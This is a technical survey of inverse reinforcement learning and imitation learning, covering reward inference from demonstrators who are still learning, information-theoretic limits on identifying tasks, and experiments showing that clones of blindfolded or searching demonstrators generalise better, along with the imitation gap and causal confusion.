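In 1998, at the beginnings of inverse reinforcement learning, Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Jacq and colleagues took up the question in 2019 and assumed that the learner's policy improves at every step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* points out that people make mistakes as they learn, so their progress may not be steady. Its method assumes instead that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that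 increases her reward fastest, and finds the reward weights whose predicted adjustments best match the real ones. It can also estimate her step size, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learner knows the step size and that it is small.

An example from Giles and Chan shows why change is informative. A person chooses between two buttons. One gives an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes they swap. If they swap half the time, the choice makes no difference, so the choices of an expert who knows this reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. But if a novice who doesn't know this gets an apple and tends to press the same button again, she probably likes apples.

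A novice's demonstrations can even distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four such candidates, under which a Boltzmann-rational expert behaved identically. Their simulated novice started with all her estimates at zero and, after each demonstration, updated them from the total discounted reward that had followed each action. When her β was 5, a learner watching her became practically certain of the true reward function within 500 demonstrations. On a 5-by-5 grid, novices were more informative than experts when both had a β of 2, which made their choices erratic, but less informative when both had a β of 10.

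### Recovering values from a known learning rule

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that a learner can infer how much several options are worth by watching a single novice choose among them, if it knows exactly what rule she follows. The novice chooses repeatedly, and each option has a fixed average reward that she has to discover. The learner sees her choices but not her rewards.

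Under one such rule, she tries all the options in turn and drops an option once its average falls too far behind the leader's. The threshold is 2√(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often she has tried each remaining option. When she drops an option, its disadvantage must roughly equal the threshold. With 10,000 rounds, an option she drops after 200 tries is about 0.61 worse than the best, and one she drops after 800 tries is about 0.30 worse. A similar calculation works for a novice who always picks the option with the highest average plus a bonus that shrinks the more the option has been tried.

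The error in these estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, nearly as fast as if the learner had seen the rewards. No method can do substantially better, so an option that the novice abandons quickly will remain hard to value. Her exploration improves the learner's estimates, although it reduces her own reward.

The learner's rule for exploring matters as much as how much she explores. If she tries options at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the one that did best, she will usually end up with a good option, but an observer can't learn from her choices how much worse the others are. Guo and colleagues add that people are known to randomise their choices, which their method does not cover.

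### When the learning rule is unknown

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can recover under weaker assumptions. One version assumes only that the novice's average regret vanishes. This means that her total regret over T rounds, measured against always taking the best action, stays below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T, such as √T.

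This is enough to find the best action. In each round the learner simply predicts that the novice's previous action is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Suppose a machine acts on these predictions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. It loses at most 1 in the first round, when there is nothing to copy. After that, it loses in each round exactly what the novice lost in the round before. Its total loss is therefore at most

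1 + f(T).

With f(T) = √T and T = 10,000, the bound is 1 + 100 = 101, or about 0.01 per round. When the task has several situations, the learner copies the demonstrator's most recent action in each, and the bound becomes f(T) plus the number of situations.

The predicted reward function is little more than a copy of the novice's behaviour, and in general no better prediction is possible for novices of this kind. A novice might happen to take the better of two actions from the first round and never try the other. She would have no regret whether the actions are worth 1 and 0 or both are worth 0.5. Whatever the learner predicts, its error, measured as the distance between the two lists of values, averages at least 0.35 per round in one of these cases, or more than 3,500 in total over 10,000 rounds. This does not contradict Guo and colleagues, because their learner is given the rule that makes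 the novice explore.

In the other version, the novice chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that converge to the true ones. She never stops making occasional errors, so the learner can infer the values from how often she makes them, as it can with an expert. It converts her choice frequencies over the whole record into values using the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula.

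For example, suppose one action is worth 1 more than another and β is 1. The novice chooses at random for 100 rounds, then learns the values and picks the better action 73.1% of the time. The learner estimates the difference in value as about 0.89 after 1,000 rounds and 0.99 after 10,000, because her early random choices matter less over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the novice's total estimation error grows like √T, the learner's total error grows only slightly faster, and its average error approaches zero. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every action, and it is weak when she takes some action very rarely. The learner also has to know β and the sum of the values.

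| What the learner tries to recover | Novice with vanishing average regret | Novice converging to Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved | Conjectured |
| Boltzmann choice probabilities under the true reward | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The values of all actions | Impossible in general | Proved |

If the conjectures hold, total errors grow like √T even when some actions are very rare. The proved result already gives a weaker guarantee for the best action, because acting on estimated values loses at most twice the largest error in them. In tasks with several situations, the learner recovers the long-term value Q of each action rather than its immediate reward. The ambiguity from potential shaping therefore remains. In Giles and Chan's simulation, changes in the novice's behaviour resolved this ambiguity.

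In all these results, the learner models the demonstrator as still learning. Giles and Chan tested what happens when it instead treats a novice as an expert, using their grid with 25 candidate reward functions. Even after 181 demonstrations, this learner gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%. The earliest demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Errors in the details of how the demonstrator learns did much less harm. When the learner assumed the right kind of learning rule but the wrong value for how far ahead she looked when updating her estimates, it still usually gave the true reward function a probability of 20% or more.

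## Theory: telling one task from others in a distribution

Many learners only have to choose among the tasks in a known distribution, not among all possible reward functions. A household robot, for example, may have a list of the few dozen chores it could be watching and a rough estimate of how common each one is. A demonstration helps it identify the intended chore if the recorded actions are more probable under that chore than under the others.

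### How evidence adds up

For two candidate tasks A and B and a demonstration D, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(a | s, A) / P(a | s, B)].

The sum over every step of the demonstration is called the log-likelihood ratio. The transition probabilities cancel because they don't depend on which task the demonstrator is pursuing. A step that is equally probable under both tasks adds zero to the sum. If the demonstrator's choices depend on what she has seen so far, s must include that history.

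In the two-armed maze, if a walker errs 20% of the time, each turn into an arm multiplies the odds that the food is there by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Four left turns and one right turn therefore give odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, that the food is on the left.

Sometimes nearly all the evidence comes from one part of a demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. It slips into water, then detours to a drying tile. One candidate task has only the lava and recharging rules, and the other also requires the agent to dry off between water and recharging. The detour makes little sense under the simpler task. If the agent had stayed dry, its route would have revealed little about the third rule. The method also gives simpler tasks a higher prior probability, so the detour has to be improbable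 enough under the simpler task to outweigh that advantage.

The learner must also allow for how easily someone could do well at each task by accident. Suppose a walker has four routes to choose from, and the learner applies the Boltzmann formula to whole routes with a β of 1. Under task A every route earns 3. Under task B the route she takes earns 2 and the others earn nothing. Her route earns more under A than under B, but all four routes earn the same under A, so its probability under A is only 0.25. Under B its probability is e²/(e² + 3), or 0.71, so the evidence favours B by nearly 3 to 1. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, prove that an earlier method that omits this correction can infer the wrong reward function, even if it has learned the best policy for every candidate.

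The same correction applies to tasks that a demonstrator either completes or fails. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), the evidence for such a task depends on how far the demonstrators' success rate exceeds that of random moves. If they succeed 90% of the time at a task that random moves complete 10% of the time, each demonstration adds about 1.76 on average to the log-likelihood, relative to random behaviour. If random moves complete it 80% of the time, each demonstration adds only about 0.04.

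### How many choices it takes

Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, limits how accurate any learner can be. In words, if the demonstrations leave a lot of uncertainty about the task, every method of guessing it must often be wrong. In symbols,

H(T | D) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where T is the task, D now stands for all the demonstrations, M is the number of candidates and e is the probability of a wrong guess. The term h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. The last term allows for not knowing which of the other M − 1 tasks is the right one if it is. When the tasks are equally likely, a simpler and slightly weaker version is

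e ≥ 1 − [I(T; D) + 1] / log₂ M,

where I(T; D) is the mutual information between task and demonstrations. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a variant with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the mutual information. That average is never smaller than the mutual information, so the bound remains valid.

Suppose there are eight equally likely tasks. Identifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a two-way choice with a 20% error rate carries at most 0.278 bits. Five such choices carry at most 1.39 bits, so by the first version of the inequality any learner will be wrong at least 27% of the time. After ten choices it must still be wrong at least 2% of the time, so near-certainty takes at least 11 choices.

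In practice the learner usually needs many more choices, because repeated choices partly duplicate each other's information. For example, suppose the demonstrator meets three kinds of junction, and knowing the correct turn at each kind would halve the number of candidate tasks. If she meets each kind 11 times, making 33 choices in total, and the learner goes by the majority of her turns at each kind, it will identify the task about 97% of the time.

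The choices must also distinguish every pair of tasks. If two of the eight tasks lead to the same behaviour everywhere, there is a one in four chance that the intended task is one of them. The learner can then only guess between the two, with an even chance of being wrong, so its error rate can never fall below one in eight. Potential shaping produces such pairs even when demonstrators are perfect.

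Researchers have used Fano's inequality to show how much data inverse reinforcement learning needs in general. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a family of problems with n states in which any learner is wrong at least half the time unless the number of samples grows at least like n log n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the inequality to show that no method can substantially improve on the rate they achieved. With d reward features and m demonstrations, every method can have a squared error of at least a constant times d/m.

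A learner that only has to perform about as well as the demonstrator may not need to identify the task. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, study how many demonstrations such a learner needs when there are N candidate reward functions and it may fall short of the demonstrator by at most ε. The number grows with log N, so going from 8 candidates to 64 only doubles it. It grows like 1/ε if the demonstrator is optimal, but can grow like 1/ε² otherwise.

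They explain the difference with a choice between two answers, only one of which earns a reward. An optimal demonstrator would always give the right answer, so a learner would need only one demonstration. The demonstrator in this example gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε. If ε is 0.01, she is right 52% of the time, and the learner needs about 1,700 demonstrations to pick the right answer with 95% confidence. If ε is 0.005, she is right 51% of the time, and the learner needs about 6,800.

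The problem disappears if the learner may return both answers and succeeds when either is right. Chakraborty and Ma prove that, in general, returning two or more answers restores the 1/ε rate however bad the demonstrator is. This is useful for a program that offers its user several solutions, but less so for a robot that has to start on one chore.

### Learning the task distribution

A learner can estimate the task distribution from earlier tasks. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) assumes that the reward weights of related tasks lie close to a common average. The method penalises each task's weights θ by (λ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖², where θ̄ is the average over tasks. This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄ that narrows as λ increases.

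The first experiments used a grid containing gold and silver, with one simulated demonstrator who liked silver, one who liked gold and one who liked both. Given 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators, the learner needed only two demonstrations from the third to find a nearly optimal policy in all five runs. Without data from the others, it needed 50 or more. A very large λ made the results erratic, probably because the learner relied too heavily on the other demonstrators. A version with neural networks did badly on simulated robots, where the underlying method worked poorly even with a single task and plenty of data.

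Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) had more success with neural networks in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, a form of meta-learning, uses many tasks to make a new one easier to learn. It looks for a starting point from which a few training steps on a few demonstrations of one task produce a reward function that predicts further demonstrations of that task. For simple models the starting point acts exactly like the centre of a Gaussian prior, but for deep networks this is only a rough approximation.

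The tasks were to find objects in simulated houses and sometimes carry them to another room. The learner trained on 1,004 tasks and saw five demonstrations of each new task.

| Starting point | Success in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Random | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Trained on the average of all tasks | 60.8% | 73.3% |

Training on the average of all tasks was worse than training from scratch, so the benefit of meta-learning came from learning how tasks vary, not just from seeing more data. The meta-learned network succeeded only 20.7% of the time in familiar houses before it saw the five demonstrations.

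Wantlin and colleagues' method needs no demonstrations for training. It assumes that every task consists of reaching some state. The agent practises reaching states it has seldom visited and learns to infer the goal state from its own trajectories. It then applies the same inference to a single demonstration by someone else.

### When the intended task is missing

Xu and colleagues assume that each new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Testing in new houses departs only mildly from this assumption, since the tasks were still to find and carry objects. If the intended task is missing from the distribution, its probability under Bayes' rule stays at zero. The probabilities of the other tasks must still sum to one, so the learner may become certain of a wrong task even if every candidate fits the demonstrations badly.

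For example, suppose a maze has three arms and the food is in the middle one, but the learner's only hypotheses are that it is in the left arm or the right arm. Its model gives the walker an 80% chance of entering the arm with the food and a 10% chance of entering each of the others. In 100 turns she goes to the middle 80 times, left 12 times and right 8 times. The middle turns are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they don't change the odds. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the left arm by 8 and each right turn divides them by 8, which leaves odds of 8⁴, or 4,096 to 1.

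The learner could notice the problem by checking how well its preferred task fits the data in absolute terms. If the food were on the left, the learner should have seen about 10 middle turns, but it saw 80. However, a learner that also estimates the walker's error rate might conclude that she is careless.

A poor set of candidates can also go unnoticed until conditions change. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* gives an example in which the demonstrators recharged without touching lava. The learner could only assign a reward to each kind of tile, and its reward function led an agent safely around the lava on the original grid. After one recharging tile was removed, the same reward function sent the agent through the lava. The demonstrators had treated avoiding lava as a rule, but the learned reward function treated lava as a penalty that the reward for recharging could outweigh.

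Enlarging the set of candidate tasks can help. Wantlin and colleagues found that their method could imitate a simulated ant that ran, jumped or flipped, once a goal could include the speed and rotation of the ant's body as well as its position. The number of demonstrations needed may grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but each added task may be hard to distinguish from one already in the set.

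### Deciding when to stop

A learner can stop watching before it has identified the task if the remaining candidates call for nearly the same behaviour. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a test. The robot plans for the most probable reward function, then draws many others from its current beliefs. For each one it calculates

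regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random),

where the three values are what the best policy, the robot's policy and random moves would earn under that reward function. A regret of 0 means that the robot's policy is optimal, and 1 means that it is no better than moving at random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when it is confident that at least 95% of the reward functions it considers plausible give a regret below a chosen limit. Because it has only a sample, it allows a margin for error. With 100 draws, for instance, it can use the second-highest regret.

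On a 5-by-5 grid, the estimated upper limit on regret fell close to zero within five or six demonstrations, each a single action in a single situation. Older worst-case guarantees, including one by Abbeel and Ng, would require over a million demonstrations for a regret of 0.1 on similar grids. Stopping when the robot's policy stops changing was less reliable, because several demonstrations in a row may carry the same information.

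When the demonstrations contained random errors, the test wrongly declared them sufficient less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of them were suboptimal. When 11 people gave the demonstrations, 14% of their actions were suboptimal in one environment and 8% in the other. The robot requested fewer demonstrations with this test than with two simpler stopping rules, and the participants' ratings of its final policy did not differ significantly between the three.

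The test's reliability depends on the candidates and the behavioural model. In the three-armed maze, the learner is almost certain that the food is on the left, so it would calculate a regret of zero and stop. Its true regret would be 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, which is worse than choosing an arm at random.

### Choosing where to watch

A learner that needs more evidence can look for situations where the remaining candidate tasks predict different behaviour. Suppose eight equally likely tasks remain and the demonstrator errs 20% of the time. A junction where four tasks predict a left turn and four a right turn provides 0.278 bits of information, while one where one task differs from the other seven provides only 0.127. Trinh and colleagues instead had the robot ask for a demonstration wherever its plausible regret was highest, which ignores differences between tasks that would not affect its performance.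 With this method, the robot had to ask about roughly 13% fewer situations.

Villin and colleagues have the learner choose whole environments. It rates each one by how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour there would depend on the parts of the reward function the learner knows least about. They tested the method with a simulated demonstrator and 100 random mazes, each with three possible goals. The learner did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100.

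The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered evenly over the open squares, which showed that she had no preference among them. The proof requires the learner to try each environment in turn first, and this slowed it down in these tests.

Choosing well which environments to watch the demonstrator in makes little difference when they all reveal much the same thing about the reward function. It helped most when some environments were similar and others were distinct. After 100 demonstrations with ten such environments available, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for choosing well, 0.196 for taking the ten in turn, and 0.244 for watching in only one. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a new environment can depend on a part of the reward function that none of the available ones reveals.

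More data also cannot correct the demonstrator's mistake about the task. Villin and colleagues consider someone who acts on a reward function slightly different from the intended one. Her demonstrations are accurate evidence about the wrong objective, so further demonstrations only make the learner more confident in it. Their guarantee therefore includes an extra error that is proportional to her own loss and does not shrink with more data. In the environments it can choose from, the learner ends up performing about as well as she does.

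If β is wrong, the limit on this extra error grows with the square of the relative error in β, so the limit is four times as large when β is off by 20% as when it is off by 10%. These guarantees cover only small mistakes. If someone confuses one chore with another, each step she takes will on average raise the odds of the wrong chore.

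## Human demonstrators who could not see the task

Zisselman and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that uninformed demonstrators can be better to copy than informed ones, even though an observer can learn almost nothing about the task from their first moves. The researchers hid part of the view from people playing videogames and operating a robot arm, then trained policies on the recordings by behavioural cloning. On tasks outside the training set, policies trained on these "blindfolded" demonstrators did much better than policies trained on people who could see everything.

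### Searching mazes

Twenty volunteers played two games. In one, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In the other, the player collects coloured keys and opens matching locks on the way to a gem. Each volunteer played the same 200 levels of each game twice, once with the whole level in view and once with only a small area around the character in view. In the maze game, this area was an eighth as wide as the level. All the recordings showed the whole level, so the two sets differed only in how the volunteers had behaved.

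Players who saw everything tended to take the shortest route. They averaged 28.6 steps across 100 maze levels, compared with 51.6 for blindfolded players. Policies cloned from either group came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the policy cloned from blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the other policy's score fell slightly.

Longer games also give a learner more steps to learn from. To check whether this explained the result, Zisselman and colleagues trained a third policy with extra full-view games, so that it had slightly more steps in total than the blindfolded games provided. All three policies learned from the same 100 levels.

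| Demonstrators copied | Recordings | Total steps | Score on new levels (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, extra games | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The extra games barely helped, so the number of steps does not explain the advantage, but the variety of situations might. Additional shortest routes through the same levels mostly pass through the same corridors, whereas blindfolded players enter dead ends and come out again. Only a clone trained on the blindfolded players' games has examples of how to leave a dead end if it strays into one.

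The size of the advantage may also depend on the learner. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, cloned shortest-path demonstrations in 100 small mazes and tested the policy on unseen ones. It solved 2% of them, rising to 34% with ten times as much training and 53% with a larger network. A learner can therefore get more from full-view demonstrations than a first attempt suggests, although even the better policies solved every training maze but failed on about half of the new ones.

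### Fitting pegs by touch

In the robot experiment, the researchers operated the arm themselves. The arm held a peg in one of ten shapes and had to push it into a matching hole, starting from a random angle of up to 60 degrees either way. For each training shape, the researchers recorded 400 insertions with a full camera view and 400 with the hole masked out of the images. With the hole masked, they had to turn the peg until it fitted, and insertions took between 74 and 194 steps on average, depending on the shape, compared with 61 to 97 with the full view.

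Zisselman and colleagues trained policies on two to five shapes and tested them on all ten, with 24 attempts per shape. Policies that imitated the masked demonstrators did better on every shape, by the widest margin when there were few training shapes. In another test with two training shapes, the researchers added random noise to the operators' images instead of masking the hole.

| What the operators saw | Successful demonstrations | Clone on square and star (training shapes) | Clone on plus (new) | Clone on ellipse (new) |
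|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100% | 96% |

The full-view clone succeeded in about five of 24 attempts on one new shape and about four of 24 on the other. The masked operators' clone failed once in 48 attempts across both shapes. Moderate noise worked nearly as well as the mask on one new shape, and it didn't require anyone to decide what to hide. The heaviest noise ruined many of the demonstrations.

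The masked operators' clone also did better on the shapes it had trained on, so its advantage is not limited to new tasks. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that it is more robust to changes in lighting and small control errors because its demonstrators could not rely on sight and had to correct themselves.

The middle rows are harder to explain. Operators succeeded about equally often at noise levels of 100 and 170, but the clone's success on the plus shape fell from 96% at 100 to 58% at 170. The stronger noise presumably hid more of the task from the operators, so hiding more is evidently not always better, even when the demonstrators still succeed.

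### The theorem

Zisselman and colleagues explain their results with a bound on how much reward the clone loses on a new task, compared with the best policy for that task. Suppose the learner gets n recordings of each of m tasks drawn from the task distribution. With high probability, and ignoring constants, the average loss is at most

R H [e_dem + e_fit + √(I k log(k/δ) / m) + log(N m/δ) / n].

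Here R is the largest total reward, H the maximum number of steps, k the number of actions and N the number of policies the learner chooses among. The bound fails with probability at most 2δ.

The factor RH appears because a wrong action at any of the H steps could lose the whole reward. The first term in the brackets, e_dem, is how often the demonstrator's action differs from the optimal one. The second, e_fit, is the share of recorded actions that the clone fails to reproduce. The last term is the usual error from learning to copy someone within the training tasks, and it shrinks with more recordings per task.

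The third term covers the step from the training tasks to new ones. I is the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal state, from which she chooses her actions. It measures how much she knows about the particular task. If she knows little, her behaviour must follow a rule that works across tasks, and a learner might pick up that rule from fewer of them. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m would, for example from 200 levels to 400. Halving the term requires dividing I by four or using four times as many tasks.

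The bound is far too loose to predict a score. In the maze game with R = 1, H = 500, k = 4 and δ = 0.05, if I is a single bit, the third term is about 0.30 for 200 levels. Multiplying it by RH gives a possible loss of about 148, although nobody can lose more than 1. Bringing this part of the bound below 1 would require over four million levels.

The proof also has a gap. The third term comes from *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which studies neural networks that compress an input into an internal representation and then predict a label from it. A network whose representation is fixed before training generalises better when that representation keeps little information beyond what the label requires. Zisselman and colleagues replace the input with the task, the representation with the demonstrator's internal state, and the label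 with her action.

But the clone predicts from the full picture, not from the demonstrator's internal state, which nobody recorded. However little the demonstrator knew, the clone could recognise each training level by its appearance, reproduce every recorded action there and fail everywhere else. For representations learned from the training data, Kawaguchi and colleagues add a term for how strongly the representation depends on that data, but the blindfold theorem has no such term. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, so it does not cover the robot arm. The experiments are therefore better evidence for blindfolding than the proof is.

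### Whether ignorance costs anything

Zisselman and colleagues say that lowering I usually has no meaningful downside. They argue that e_dem is typically zero when the only reward is for success, and at most about log H when rewards arrive throughout the task.

The first claim is right if detours don't reduce the reward. When reaching the cheese earns 1 however long it takes, a player who searches and always finds it in time does as well as one who goes straight there. This roughly describes the maze and the masked pegs, where every demonstration succeeded. But suppose each step reduces the value of the cheese by 1%. A route of 28.6 steps then earns about 0.75 and one of 51.6 steps about 0.60, so searching reduces the reward by a fifth. At the heaviest noise level, 42% of the demonstrations failed.

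For the second claim they cite Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, who studied robots trained in many varied simulations. Such a robot does not know which simulation matches the real world, so, like a blindfolded demonstrator, it has to find out as it acts. Chen and colleagues bound the reward it loses compared with a robot that knew from the start:

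- The loss grows like log³ H if there are finitely many candidate worlds, any two of them differ clearly somewhere, and the robot can always get from any state to any other within a limited average time.
- It grows roughly like √H if the worlds are not clearly different, or if there are infinitely many that vary smoothly.
- It can grow like H, which is as bad as possible, if some states cannot be reached again.

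These results are weaker than the claim. The best case is log³ H, not log H. For the 1,000 steps allowed in the key-and-lock game, log³ H is about 330, a third of the worst possible loss if constants are ignored. Chen and colleagues also bound lost reward, whereas e_dem is a frequency of errors. A frequency can never exceed 1, so a limit of log H does not constrain it.

The third case matters most in practice. If a door locks behind a walker who enters the wrong arm of a maze, she cannot try again. An uninformed walker then misses the food half the time, and so does her clone. Blindfolding therefore suits tasks in which people can undo their mistakes.

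### How much the blindfold hid

Nobody has measured I in these experiments. Zisselman and colleagues report the number of steps, the share of possible situations that demonstrators visited, and how evenly they spread their time across those situations. These figures measure how widely people searched, not how little they knew. The entropy over the arm's angles, which measures how evenly people searched, was almost the same at the heaviest noise level (3.46) as under the mask (3.52), but the clones' results were very different.

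For the games, Zisselman and colleagues kept only successful recordings, which may also have restored some of the task information that the blindfold withheld. For example, if a walker in a two-armed maze doesn't know where the food is, her first turn carries no information about its location. But if she gets only that turn, and someone discards every recording in which she missed the food, each remaining turn points to the food and carries a full bit of information that she never had.

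This filter probably changed little in the maze game. Players had 500 steps and needed about 52 on average, and the table lists 2,000 recordings of blindfolded players, exactly the number that 20 people playing 100 levels each would produce. The filter would matter much more in a task that blindfolded people often fail.

Volunteers also played every level in both conditions, so some may have remembered parts of a layout. With the pegs, the operators presumably knew which shape the gripper was holding. Because the theorem treats each shape as a task, the mask would then have hidden the hole's angle more than the identity of the task. A classifier trained to guess the level or shape from the recorded actions could check this. Its accuracy would give a lower limit on I, because the actions cannot contain more task information than the demonstrator had.

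### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

In the maze experiment, the learner could see everything that players with a full view saw. Their clone failed because it did not learn to use the picture well enough. A different failure occurs when an expert acts on facts the learner will never have. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the expert's and learner's policies the imitation gap.

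They prove that the best a clone can do, by the usual measure of imitation, is to average the expert's policy over everything it cannot see:

π_clone(a | o) = E[π_expert(a | s) | o],

where s is the full situation and o is the part of it that the learner observes. An average of good policies can be a very bad one. One of their examples has a goal at one end of a corridor, and the agent starts in the middle. Say that each end is 10 squares away and the learner can see one square ahead. The expert knows where the goal is and gets there in 10 steps. A sensible searcher would walk to one end and turn round if necessary, which takes 19 steps on average. The clone moves left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view, and needs about 91.

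In a second example there are four doors. The first is worth 1 but opens only with a code that the learner would have to discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 and two are worth −2, and the good one changes each time. An expert who knows which one is good opens it at once. Because the expert never touches the first door, the clone learns to choose among the other three at random, for an expected reward of −0.67, when it could have earned 1 by working out the code.

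*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point more generally: a learner cannot copy exploration that nobody demonstrates. The gap can make imitation worse than learning without an expert. In Weihs and colleagues' tests, simulated robots searching for objects succeeded 13.6% of the time when they learned only by imitation and 31.6% when they learned only from rewards. Their method imitates the expert only where the learner can see enough to predict what the expert will do, and learns from rewards elsewhere. It succeeded 29.9% of the time on this task but learned faster than either alternative, and it beat both at navigating to a given location.

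How well a learner can imitate an expert depends on whether they have the same view of the task. In a larger version of the corridor task, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the learner and the expert could see. Learners did nearly as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when the expert saw even slightly farther. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for automated driving, includes a small test that showed the same pattern. A learner with a partial view failed to learn from an expert who always knew where the goal was, but quickly learned the best policy from an expert with the same partial view.

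An unequal view does not always cause a gap. *RAIL* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding one, which is that the expert's observation does not help predict the expert's action once the learner's observation is known. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a driver who hears other cars' horns, which a video recording leaves out. The learner can still imitate her because its view of the cars behind and beside it is a sufficient substitute for the sound. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), the bound on the learner's loss includes a term for the expert's private information, and this term disappears if the learner's history reveals that information.

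### Experts that have to search

The imitation gap suggests another reason to restrict what a demonstrator sees. *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with computer programs as demonstrators. Each program demonstrated how to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as possible in a simulated home within a fixed number of steps. One had the location of every target. Another used only what it had seen so far and information about what different kinds of room tend to contain. A third only covered unexplored space. The robots that learned from these programs had a camera but no map.

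| Expert | Expert's finds in 150 steps | Learner's finds in 150 steps | Expert's finds in 2,000 steps | Learner's finds in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where all targets are | 91.3% | 28.3% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Does not know what unentered rooms contain | 45.7% | 31.6% | 98.0% | 72.7% |
| Covers unexplored space | 24.4% | 25.6% | 93.8% | 68.5% |

Learners did better when trained on the expert that had to search than on the fully informed expert, even though the fully informed expert was the best at the task. The differences between learners are modest, however, and each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. When Meher and colleagues removed the countdown of remaining steps from the training data, the searching expert's lead at 2,000 steps fell from 7.2 points to 1.7. They also caution that the two experts differed in how they planned as well as in what they knew: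 one planned a route between objects and the other between rooms. A room-planning expert that knew every room's contents would give a cleaner comparison.

Language models have a similar problem in self-distillation, where a model trains to imitate the answers it gives when it has extra information, such as the correct solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that the more a model is told about the answer, the shorter its reasoning becomes and the less uncertainty it expresses. A model that has seen the solution has little reason to doubt or check its work, so its reasoning contains few examples of either. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on programming, science, mathematics and tool use. The gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and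 came largely from overfitting or from reasoning habits the models already had.

### When the learner sees too much

A learner can also go wrong when it sees everything the expert saw, because it does not know which parts of the view she was responding to. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driver who brakes for a pedestrian in a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever she brakes. A learner trained on recordings that show the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, and then it never starts to brake. With the dashboard covered, the same learner has to rely on the pedestrian instead.

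Tests on recorded data do not reveal the mistake. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which one policy saw the car's recent path and another did not. The policy that saw the path predicted the expert's actions better in recordings it had not trained on, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

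*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as a common misleading cue, because people usually keep doing what they were just doing. The corridor example shows how this can combine with the imitation gap. Whenever the expert's first step is to the right, the goal is on the right. A clone with a memory can therefore treat its own random first step as evidence of where the goal is. It then walks to that end, and if the goal is not there, it has no demonstration of turning back to imitate.

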